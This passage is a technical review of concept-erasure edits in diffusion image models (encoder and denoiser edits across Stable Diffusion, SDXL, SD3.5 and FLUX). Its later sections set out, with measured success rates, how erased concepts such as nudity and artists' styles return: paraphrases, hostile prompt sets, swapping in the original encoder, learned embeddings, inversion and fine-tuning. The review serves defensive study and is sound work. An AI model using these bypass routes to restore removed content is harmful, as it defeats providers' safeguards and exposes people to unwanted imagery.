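The obvious remedy is to edit both encoders. DiffQuickFix would need a separate key, value and matrix for each, which should take only a few seconds in total. ReFACT could run its search once for each encoder, because both produce an end-of-sequence vector that CLIP's training matched with images. Neither method would need new mathematics, but nobody seems to have published results for editing both encoders in SDXL.

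An edit to cross-attention avoids this problem. The joined vector is a single key for $W_K$ and $W_V$, so one formula covers both encoders' representations of the concept.

### LocoEdit moves the edit to the denoiser

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found no single place to edit in the newer encoders, so they turned to the cross-attention layers. To choose which layers to edit, they give a few neighbouring layers the text vectors of a different prompt, such as "a painting", while the others still receive those of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. Their method, LocoGen, searches for the smallest group of neighbouring layers for which this happens.

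In SDXL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control a style, an object or a fact. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from across the models tested, made before and after a swap in the controlling layers, and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of their judgements.

LocoEdit then changes $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the chosen layers with the least-squares formula from DiffQuickFix. The key is the encoder's output at the last subject token. LocoEdit removed styles and objects and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. For styles, the CLIP score fell less in SDXL and version 2.1 than in version 1.5. Updates to facts worked about equally well in all three.

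SDXL also passes a summary vector from its larger encoder to the denoiser, bypassing cross-attention. LocoEdit succeeds without changing this vector, which suggests that the vector alone contributes little to a style.

DeepFloyd was much harder to edit. The layers that controlled an attribute varied from prompt to prompt. The controlling layer was 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch, 12 for Van Gogh's style and 16 for Monet's. The closed-form edit did not work well even when Basu, Rezaei and colleagues applied it to the layers that LocoGen had found for a prompt.

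### Why T5 is harder

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the failure to T5's attention. T5 lacks CLIP's causal mask, so "Van" and even "house", at the start of the prompt, can take in information from "Gogh". They say that tokens after the name also carry essential information about it, so changing what the denoiser does with the vector at "Gogh" is not enough.

This can't be the whole explanation, because tokens after the name also carry the concept in CLIP. The end-of-sequence and padding vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain much of it, yet LocoEdit works on models of that family. Perhaps those vectors are similar enough to the one at the last subject token that the edit affects them too, and this may be less true in T5. DeepFloyd also differs from Stable Diffusion in other ways, such as generating pixels directly instead of a compressed grid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the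 effect of the encoder.

Two-way attention also makes it harder to edit inside the encoder. In CLIP, the key for "Van Gogh" at the start of a prompt is the same whatever follows, but in T5, once attention has mixed the words, the key differs between "Van Gogh painting of a tree" and "Van Gogh painting of a car". ReFACT averages the key over several prompts, and for T5 those prompts would have to vary the words on both sides of the name.

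In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that T5 concentrates meaning more than this account suggests. They worked mainly with FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. For each token of a word or phrase, they kept that token's output vector, replaced all the others with padding vectors, and generated an image. A vision-language model then judged whether the image showed what the word or phrase described.

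In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough on its own, and usually only one or two of an item's tokens were. These tokens do not always include the last one. The sufficient token was "Gate" in "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge" and "lic" in "pelican", which T5 splits into "pe", "lic" and "an". An edit that always targets the last subject token would miss both.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether one item's tokens carried information about another item in the same prompt. They found this in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs, and information passed from later items to earlier ones about as often as the reverse. In "a pool by a table", for instance, the vector at "pool" came to represent a pool table. CLIP's mask prevents information from passing from later tokens to earlier ones.

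Given these results, editing T5 at one or two well-chosen tokens might work. Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier that predicts from the encoder's output which tokens are redundant, with 83% accuracy. But their test only shows which tokens can convey an item on their own. After an edit, weak traces of the item in several other tokens might still combine to produce a recognisable image.

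In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) show how much such traces can matter, although they tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP. They trained the encoder to remove nudity by changing the vectors either at all non-padding tokens of the training prompts or only at the words that name the concept. On one set of hostile prompts, the attack success rate was 1.2% with all tokens and 28.3% with only the naming words. In T5, words before the concept's name can also carry traces, so the difference could be larger there.

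*EraseAnything++* (2026) gives a different reason why T5 is difficult, namely that CLIP aligns images with words while T5 represents whole sentences. This overstates the difference, because CLIP's training matched whole captions with images. The direction of attention is a more specific explanation and is easier to test.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has three text encoders, two CLIP encoders and T5. Each CLIP encoder supplies token vectors and a summary vector for the whole prompt, while T5 supplies only token vectors. The model joins the token vectors from CLIP and T5 end to end in one sequence. Its developers designed this family of models to work without T5, so an edit to T5 alone would leave the CLIP encoders able to convey many concepts.

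In FLUX.1, by contrast, CLIP supplies only the summary vector and T5 supplies all the token vectors, according to Farashah and colleagues. Editing FLUX.1's CLIP encoder therefore can't change any of the vectors that stand for individual words.

Both models also replace cross-attention with joint attention, in which image patches and text tokens are processed together in the same attention layers. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for FLUX. Unlike cross-attention, joint attention updates the text vectors from layer to layer, so the keys in a later layer depend on the image as well as the prompt. This makes LocoEdit and UCE harder to transfer to these models.

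Lee and colleagues tested DiffQuickFix on FLUX.1-dev by editing only the CLIP encoder, and compared it with UCE. The table shows the percentage of images with detected nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are sets of hostile prompts, and I2P consists of prompts from real users.

| Edit to FLUX.1-dev | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 |
| DiffQuickFix | 57.89 | 12.20 | 4.44 |
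| UCE | 65.26 | 9.30 | 3.27 |

DiffQuickFix halved the nudity on MMA's hostile prompts but had almost no effect on I2P's ordinary ones. This may be because attackers use a CLIP encoder to craft hostile prompts, which are often strings of word fragments that carry less meaning in T5. On ordinary prompts, T5 may compensate for the edit, as with HiRM-R.

UCE also left a lot of nudity on the Ring-A-Bell set, so the problem isn't limited to encoder edits. But it did better than DiffQuickFix on the other two sets, perhaps because it can change how the denoiser responds to T5's vectors.

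### Training all the encoders

Changing several encoders together can work, as it does in TEA. For each encoder, Farashah and colleagues train a small classifier to tell the token vectors of prompts with the concept from those of similar, harmless prompts without it. They also train the encoder to make the two sets of vectors indistinguishable. A further loss term keeps the vectors of the harmless prompts close to their originals. For nudity, they used 50 prompts, each with five harmless counterparts.

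They trained all three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large this way. For FLUX.1-dev, they reused the trained CLIP and T5 encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large without further training. The table gives the average attack success rate over three sets of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Encoders changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 92.58% | 1.14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | 42.79% | 7.49% |
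| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5, reused | 66.24% | 24.51% |

The nudity rate remaining on FLUX probably overstates how often the edit fails. Farashah and colleagues found that the nudity detector often reacted to the bare shoulders or midriffs of clothed people. When they had a vision-language model judge the same images, the rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 46.84% before the edit to 16.46% after it, and the rates on the other two sets ended below 1%.

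On FLUX, TEA reduced detected nudity on MMA by 82%, compared with 52% for DiffQuickFix, while both reduced it by about a third on Ring-A-Bell. These results don't establish whether editing the T5 encoder explains TEA's larger reduction on MMA, because the two groups started from quite different rates for the unedited model and the methods differ in much more than the choice of encoders. Testing a version of TEA that changed only the CLIP encoder would show how much editing T5 contributes.

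Removing an artist's style was less selective in the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Farashah and colleagues measured how much the edit changed images using LPIPS, where higher scores mean a more visible change. When they removed Kelly McKernan's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, images for McKernan prompts changed by 0.38 and images for other artists by 0.22. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the figures were 0.39 and 0.30. When they removed Van Gogh's style, the change in images for other artists was also larger in the newer model, at 0.26 compared with 0.18, but images for Van Gogh prompts changed more too.

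### What a closed-form edit would need

Lee and colleagues' test of DiffQuickFix appears to be the only published test of a closed-form encoder edit on a model with several encoders. In the main tests of their 2026 paper, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compared their method with eight others on FLUX.1-dev, none of which edits the text encoder.

The formulas don't depend on CLIP. T5 and language models also have linear layers with keys and values. T5-XXL, the version in FLUX.1, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of CLIP's 768, and its larger matrices would leave more room for separate concepts.

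Finding the new value is harder. ReFACT compares end-of-sequence vectors, which works because CLIP's training made that vector a summary of the caption. T5 has no equivalent, so the search would need another target, such as the vectors at all tokens. ReFACT could also no longer use a photograph as the target, because T5 has no matching image encoder. EMCID's noise loss looks easier to adapt because it compares the denoiser's predictions, so it can work with any encoder. But gradients would have to pass through a much larger denoiser, and the user would have to search for values in several encoders, together or in turn.

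Models such as SANA, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev use a language model as their only text encoder, which should remove some of these obstacles. They have no second encoder to supply the old concept, and causal attention again makes the last subject token the first position that can encode the full name. Kaplan and colleagues tested SANA and found that meaning is concentrated in a few tokens, broadly as in FLUX. They attribute the slight differences partly to causal attention.

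Meng and colleagues made ROME for causal language models, but it searches for a value that changes the model's next word. An image model uses the language model's internal vectors instead, and an edit that makes the language model output "Joe Biden" might not change those vectors enough to make the denoiser draw him. A suitable search would have to evaluate the value by its effect on the image, as EMCID does.

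## Does the edit survive when the encoder is replaced or bypassed?

An encoder edit leaves the denoiser able to generate everything it could before. The old concept stays out of the images only as long as the denoiser receives no vectors that evoke it. The denoiser can still receive such vectors if a prompt suggests the concept without naming it, someone puts the original encoder back, the input isn't ordinary text, or later training restores the old encoding.

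### Prompts that don't name the concept

A closed-form edit may have little effect on a phrase whose key is very different from the edited one. After using DiffQuickFix to remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues tested prompts that didn't contain his exact name. They asked for a house in the style of a "tormented Dutch artist", a "Dutch artist with one ear" and the misspelled "van gog". The removal worked for these prompts, but not for the "Starry Night painting" prompt mentioned earlier. A lack of shared tokens with the painter's name can't fully explain the difference, because the two phrases about a Dutch artist share none either. Stable Diffusion has memorised *The Starry Night*, so the title may evoke the painting very strongly, whereas "tormented Dutch artist" may never have evoked one particular painter. A paraphrase tests the edit only if it produced the old style before the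 edit. The evidence is also limited to example images for four prompts, too few to estimate how often paraphrases still produce a removed style.

A provider could deal with a known title by adding it as another key-value pair, and Basu and colleagues expect their joint edit to handle such cases. However, the provider has to think of each phrase in advance.

Adding pairs helps less when the concept is part of something else. Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but the Eiffel Tower still appeared in images for prompts about the scenery of Paris. To prevent this, the encoder would have to output vectors for "Paris" that represent the city without the tower, and no short phrase produces those vectors. EMCID can use photographs to search for a value, so pictures of other parts of Paris might provide a suitable one.

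Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that closed-form edits to the denoiser have a similar weakness. UCE and related methods also represent a concept by the text encoder's response to a few short prompts that name it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, they write that paraphrases which don't name the concept "consistently bypass the edit". They call their method PURE in that version and CASE in the current one.

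Moon and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two ways to represent a concept, both starting from the same six short prompts. One uses the text encoder's vectors. The other uses cross-attention activations, which are the blends of $V$ vectors that image positions receive during generation. For each representation, the researchers extracted the main directions and trained a simple classifier on them. On new prompts with more natural and varied wording, the classifier that used activations recognised the concept about five times as often as the one that used encoder vectors. This measures only recall, so it doesn't show how often each classifier mistook other prompts for the concept.

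CASE builds its edit from these activations. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the directions of the unwanted concept and $P_R$ the projection onto the directions of concepts to keep. CASE multiplies each layer's $W_K$ and $W_V$ by

$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

If a vector $x$ lies entirely in the kept directions, $(I-P_R)x$ is zero, so $E$ leaves $x$ unchanged. $E$ removes the component along the unwanted directions from any vector at right angles to the kept ones.

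The table shows how often a detector still found the removed concept in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 10,000 prompts with varied wording for each concept. CURE is another closed-form denoiser edit built from text vectors.

| Removed concepts | Unedited | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three painters' styles | 65.5% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 20.7% |
| Three fictional characters | 85.5% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
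| Three celebrities | 68.5% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 10.2% |

These results support the argument for styles, and for CURE they support it in every category. But UCE removed the characters and celebrities more thoroughly than CASE did, so an edit built from names doesn't always fail on varied prompts, perhaps because many of those prompts still contain the name. UCE also did more damage to other painters' styles, which the detector recognised in 14.0% of images after UCE, compared with 60.1% after CASE and 63.6% before any edit.

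Moon and colleagues did not test any encoder edits, but their objection should also apply to DiffQuickFix and ReFACT, since both take their keys from short phrases containing the name. An encoder edit can't use CASE's solution, however, because the text encoder finishes running before cross-attention produces any activations. EMCID uses the denoiser to find a better value, but its key, which determines which prompts the edit affects, still comes from text alone.

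More varied text could help. For TEA, Farashah and colleagues trained on prompts that describe whole scenes, such as a nude ballet dancer, instead of only naming the concept. A language model wrote harmless counterparts that keep the setting and the activity, such as "ballet dancer in leotard stretching". A closed-form edit could collect keys from prompts like these, but someone would have to decide which token to edit when no single phrase names the concept.

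Automatically searching for more trigger words also has limits. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) introduces PARSE, a denoiser edit that repeatedly searches for words that bring the concept back. It searches only single entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary and prompts built from templates, and the paper acknowledges that this may be too narrow for concepts that depend on several words or on context. "Starry Night" is probably such a concept, because neither word alone points to Van Gogh.

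### Putting the original encoder back

Because these edits change only the encoder, replacing the edited encoder with the original restores the unedited model's exact weights. The same prompt, seed and settings then produce the same image as before the edit. This applies to every encoder edit, including AdvUnlearn, however well it resists hostile prompts. Being able to swap encoders is also useful, since people can move an edited encoder into another model.

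Users of a hosted service can't change the encoder because the model runs on the provider's servers, so the edit only has to withstand the inputs that the service accepts. If the service accepts only text, the main risks are paraphrases and hostile prompts.

If the provider releases the weights, anyone can replace the edited encoder. The original encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the CLIP encoder that OpenAI published, so a provider who distributes an edited copy can't stop users from getting the original. Someone could also undo the edit by accident by combining the denoiser with a standard copy of CLIP. In a model with several encoders, the old concept may remain available without a swap, because an unedited encoder can still convey it.

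A denoiser edit stays in place when someone puts the original encoder back, but it gives little protection if the original denoiser is also public, as it is for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is more useful for a new model that combines a new denoiser with a public encoder, because the provider can edit the denoiser before release and never publish the original weights. An encoder edit could offer the same protection only if the provider had trained its own encoder and kept the unedited version private.

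### Inputs other than ordinary text

Many image tools accept more than a written prompt. Textual Inversion, a personalisation method, learns a vector for a made-up word from example pictures. Image editing tools often use inversion, which runs the generation process backwards from a picture to find starting noise that would lead to it. The denoiser then starts from that noise instead of random noise.

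These inputs bypass the encoder to different extents. Textual Inversion normally supplies an input vector that passes through all the encoder's blocks, including the edited one. The edit can still act on this vector, but the new word's key may differ enough from the concept's to receive little of the correction. Training on the edited model can also find a vector that compensates for the edit. If a tool lets users supply finished text vectors directly to the denoiser, the encoder is not used and the edit has no effect.

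Inverted noise reaches the denoiser separately from the text. With an empty prompt, the encoder supplies only the vectors for empty text, which an edit to "Van Gogh" should hardly change. The edited model should then produce nearly the same image from that noise as the unedited model would.

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how often removed concepts reappear with such inputs. They tested three denoiser edits, ESD, UCE and Receler, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler adds small modules to the cross-attention layers and trains them against hostile prompts. They cite DiffQuickFix but did not test any encoder edit.

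The removed concepts were ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats. Weng and colleagues used an object detector to measure the share of images that still contained the concept. With ordinary prompts, the detector found the concept in 96.1% of the unedited model's images. The last two rows of the table use an empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
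| Hostile prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise from inverting with the unedited model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise from inverting with the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

If a hosted service accepts embeddings but keeps its edited weights private, an attacker has to learn the embeddings on a similar public model. In the basic test, this gave much lower success rates than with access to the weights. But when Weng and colleagues slightly disturbed the example pictures first, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, and hardly changed for Receler. Keeping the weights private therefore helps less than the basic test suggests.

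The rates for inverted noise are harder to interpret. Inversion is roughly the reverse of generation, so inverting a picture and then generating from the result with the same model tends to return the original picture. A rate near 95% may show only that the model can reconstruct a picture it was given. A provider who removed a concept would want to know whether the model can still draw it without being given such a picture, and the rate doesn't establish that. The provider may still object to the result, for example if people use the tool to alter photographs of a real person.

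UCE's 95.2% is probably the best guide to how well an encoder edit would work with an empty prompt. UCE changes only how cross-attention processes text, and an encoder edit doesn't change the denoiser, so neither has much influence when there is no text.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence called IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses cross-attention to find the parts of the image that belong to the removed concept and replaces them with noise. In the most difficult test, with noise from the edited model and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the rate to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. A hosted service could add this defence to an encoder edit, but it would probably have to keep the original encoder to locate the removed concept, because the edited encoder would locate the replacement instead. Anyone who runs released weights on their own computer can leave IRECE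 out.

### Retraining the encoder

Basu and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights could restore Van Gogh's style by fine-tuning only the text encoder on his paintings and their captions, but they did not test this.

Retraining the edited encoder would likely restore a removed style. The denoiser can still generate images in Van Gogh's style, so the training only has to make the encoder produce suitable vectors for his name again. DiffQuickFix broke this link by changing one matrix, and a similarly small change should be able to restore it. Retraining matters more when the provider has kept the unedited encoder private, because a public one could be swapped back in.

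Fine-tuning for another purpose might also weaken an edit. People often train released models on a new subject or style, and some of this training changes the text encoder. If the training pictures resemble the removed concept, the old link could return without anyone intending it. The formulas for ReFACT, DiffQuickFix and EMCID include nothing to protect an edit from later changes to the weights.

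Denoiser edits have a similar problem. According to Weng and colleagues, George and colleagues (2025) revived erased concepts by fine-tuning a model on a few samples. Reviving a concept may be harder after some denoiser edits than after an encoder edit, because fine-tuning may have to restore part of the model's ability to draw the concept as well as the concept's link to its name.

### What remains after a denoiser edit?

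*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects an edit can have. Avoidance steers the model away from a concept but leaves its ability to generate the concept intact. Removal makes the model unlikely to generate the concept in any circumstances. By these definitions, an encoder edit can only be avoidance, but experiments are needed to determine whether a denoiser edit achieves removal.

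Lu and colleagues tested seven denoiser edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. RECE works like UCE but repeats the edit to remove further vectors that bring the concept back. ESD-u, unlike ESD-x, fine-tunes parts of the denoiser other than cross-attention. The Task Vector method trains the model to produce the concept more often and then applies the opposite weight change. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

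The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept in three tests, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts. For the third column, the unedited model ran the first 5 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the image.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embedding | Image begun by the unedited model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
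| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

All seven edits looked successful with ordinary prompts, but learned embeddings brought the concept back in most images after UCE, ESD-x and RECE. These are the edits that focus on cross-attention, where the text enters the denoiser. The three methods that best prevented the concept's return also damaged unrelated concepts most.

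A low score in one of these tests doesn't prove that the concept is gone. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited model generated the first 10 steps instead of the first 5. HiRM-S did well in a similar test without changing the denoiser, so the result also depends on how strongly the new text vectors steer the image away from the concept.

The images a model generates in place of the concept don't conclusively show whether it was removed either. Lu and colleagues found that models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector often produced one consistent alternative, while those edited with ESD produced more varied images. They associate consistency with removal but acknowledge exceptions. DiffQuickFix is probably one, because it maps a concept to a fixed replacement without removing anything from the denoiser.

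The sampler can also affect the result. The standard test used a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start. With another common sampler, which adds noise at each step, recognition of the removed concept averaged 13% for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. A provider should therefore test an edit with every sampler it offers.

### Restoring activations inside the denoiser

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the erased concept inside the edited denoiser. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compared the original model's features for pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog", and identified the features that responded less after the edit. They then added the original model's values for these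 features to the edited model's activations. They used the same additions for every test prompt and seed, and did not change the weights.

Researchers tested six denoiser edits, including UCE, ESD and MACE, with 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable images for the test. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than after adding random features, and the difference in scores was statistically significant.

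| Type of concept | Recovered | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 | 28 |
| Styles | 5 | 19 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 | 20 |

The count of 40 recoveries out of 67 is probably too high, because Shi and colleagues chose the layers by two different rules and counted a concept if either rule worked on the same test images. Separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37. They call these results exploratory and also ran new tests with the settings fixed beforehand. In the new test for cats after UCE, the detector found the concept in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. The difference is real but falls short of their threshold, and the original test had found cats in 76% of images.

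A small test on FLUX used DP to remove English springers. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images after the targeted additions and in 8 of 48 after random ones, which is little evidence that the targeted additions brought the concept back.

A simpler intervention brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, so the low number for styles doesn't mean that the edits removed them. This intervention added the average difference between the original model's activations for the two kinds of prompt. A failed recovery may therefore mean that the test used the wrong features.

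A successful recovery is also hard to interpret, because the added values come from the original model and carry information about the concept. Shi and colleagues found that adding these values could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model must still be able to turn the values into a cat, but the test doesn't show that it can produce them itself. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about the concept remains after an edit.

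Basu and colleagues' experiment, which brought back an object by restoring a single denoiser layer, partly answers this question for encoder edits. Their denoiser was unedited, as it is after an encoder edit, so the same intervention should work on a model edited with DiffQuickFix.

Neither audit shows that editing cross-attention deletes what the denoiser has learned about a concept. UCE and an encoder edit both mainly change the link between a prompt and an image, but UCE edits a component that stays in place when someone swaps the encoder. This is an advantage for a provider that releases its weights, if the unedited denoiser has never been public. But it offers limited protection against someone who can use those weights to learn an embedding, since the concept returned in 71.2% of Lu and colleagues' images and 90.4% of Weng and colleagues'. Retraining the whole model on data without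 the concept would address the cause, but Weng and colleagues note that this is expensive and often makes the images worse.
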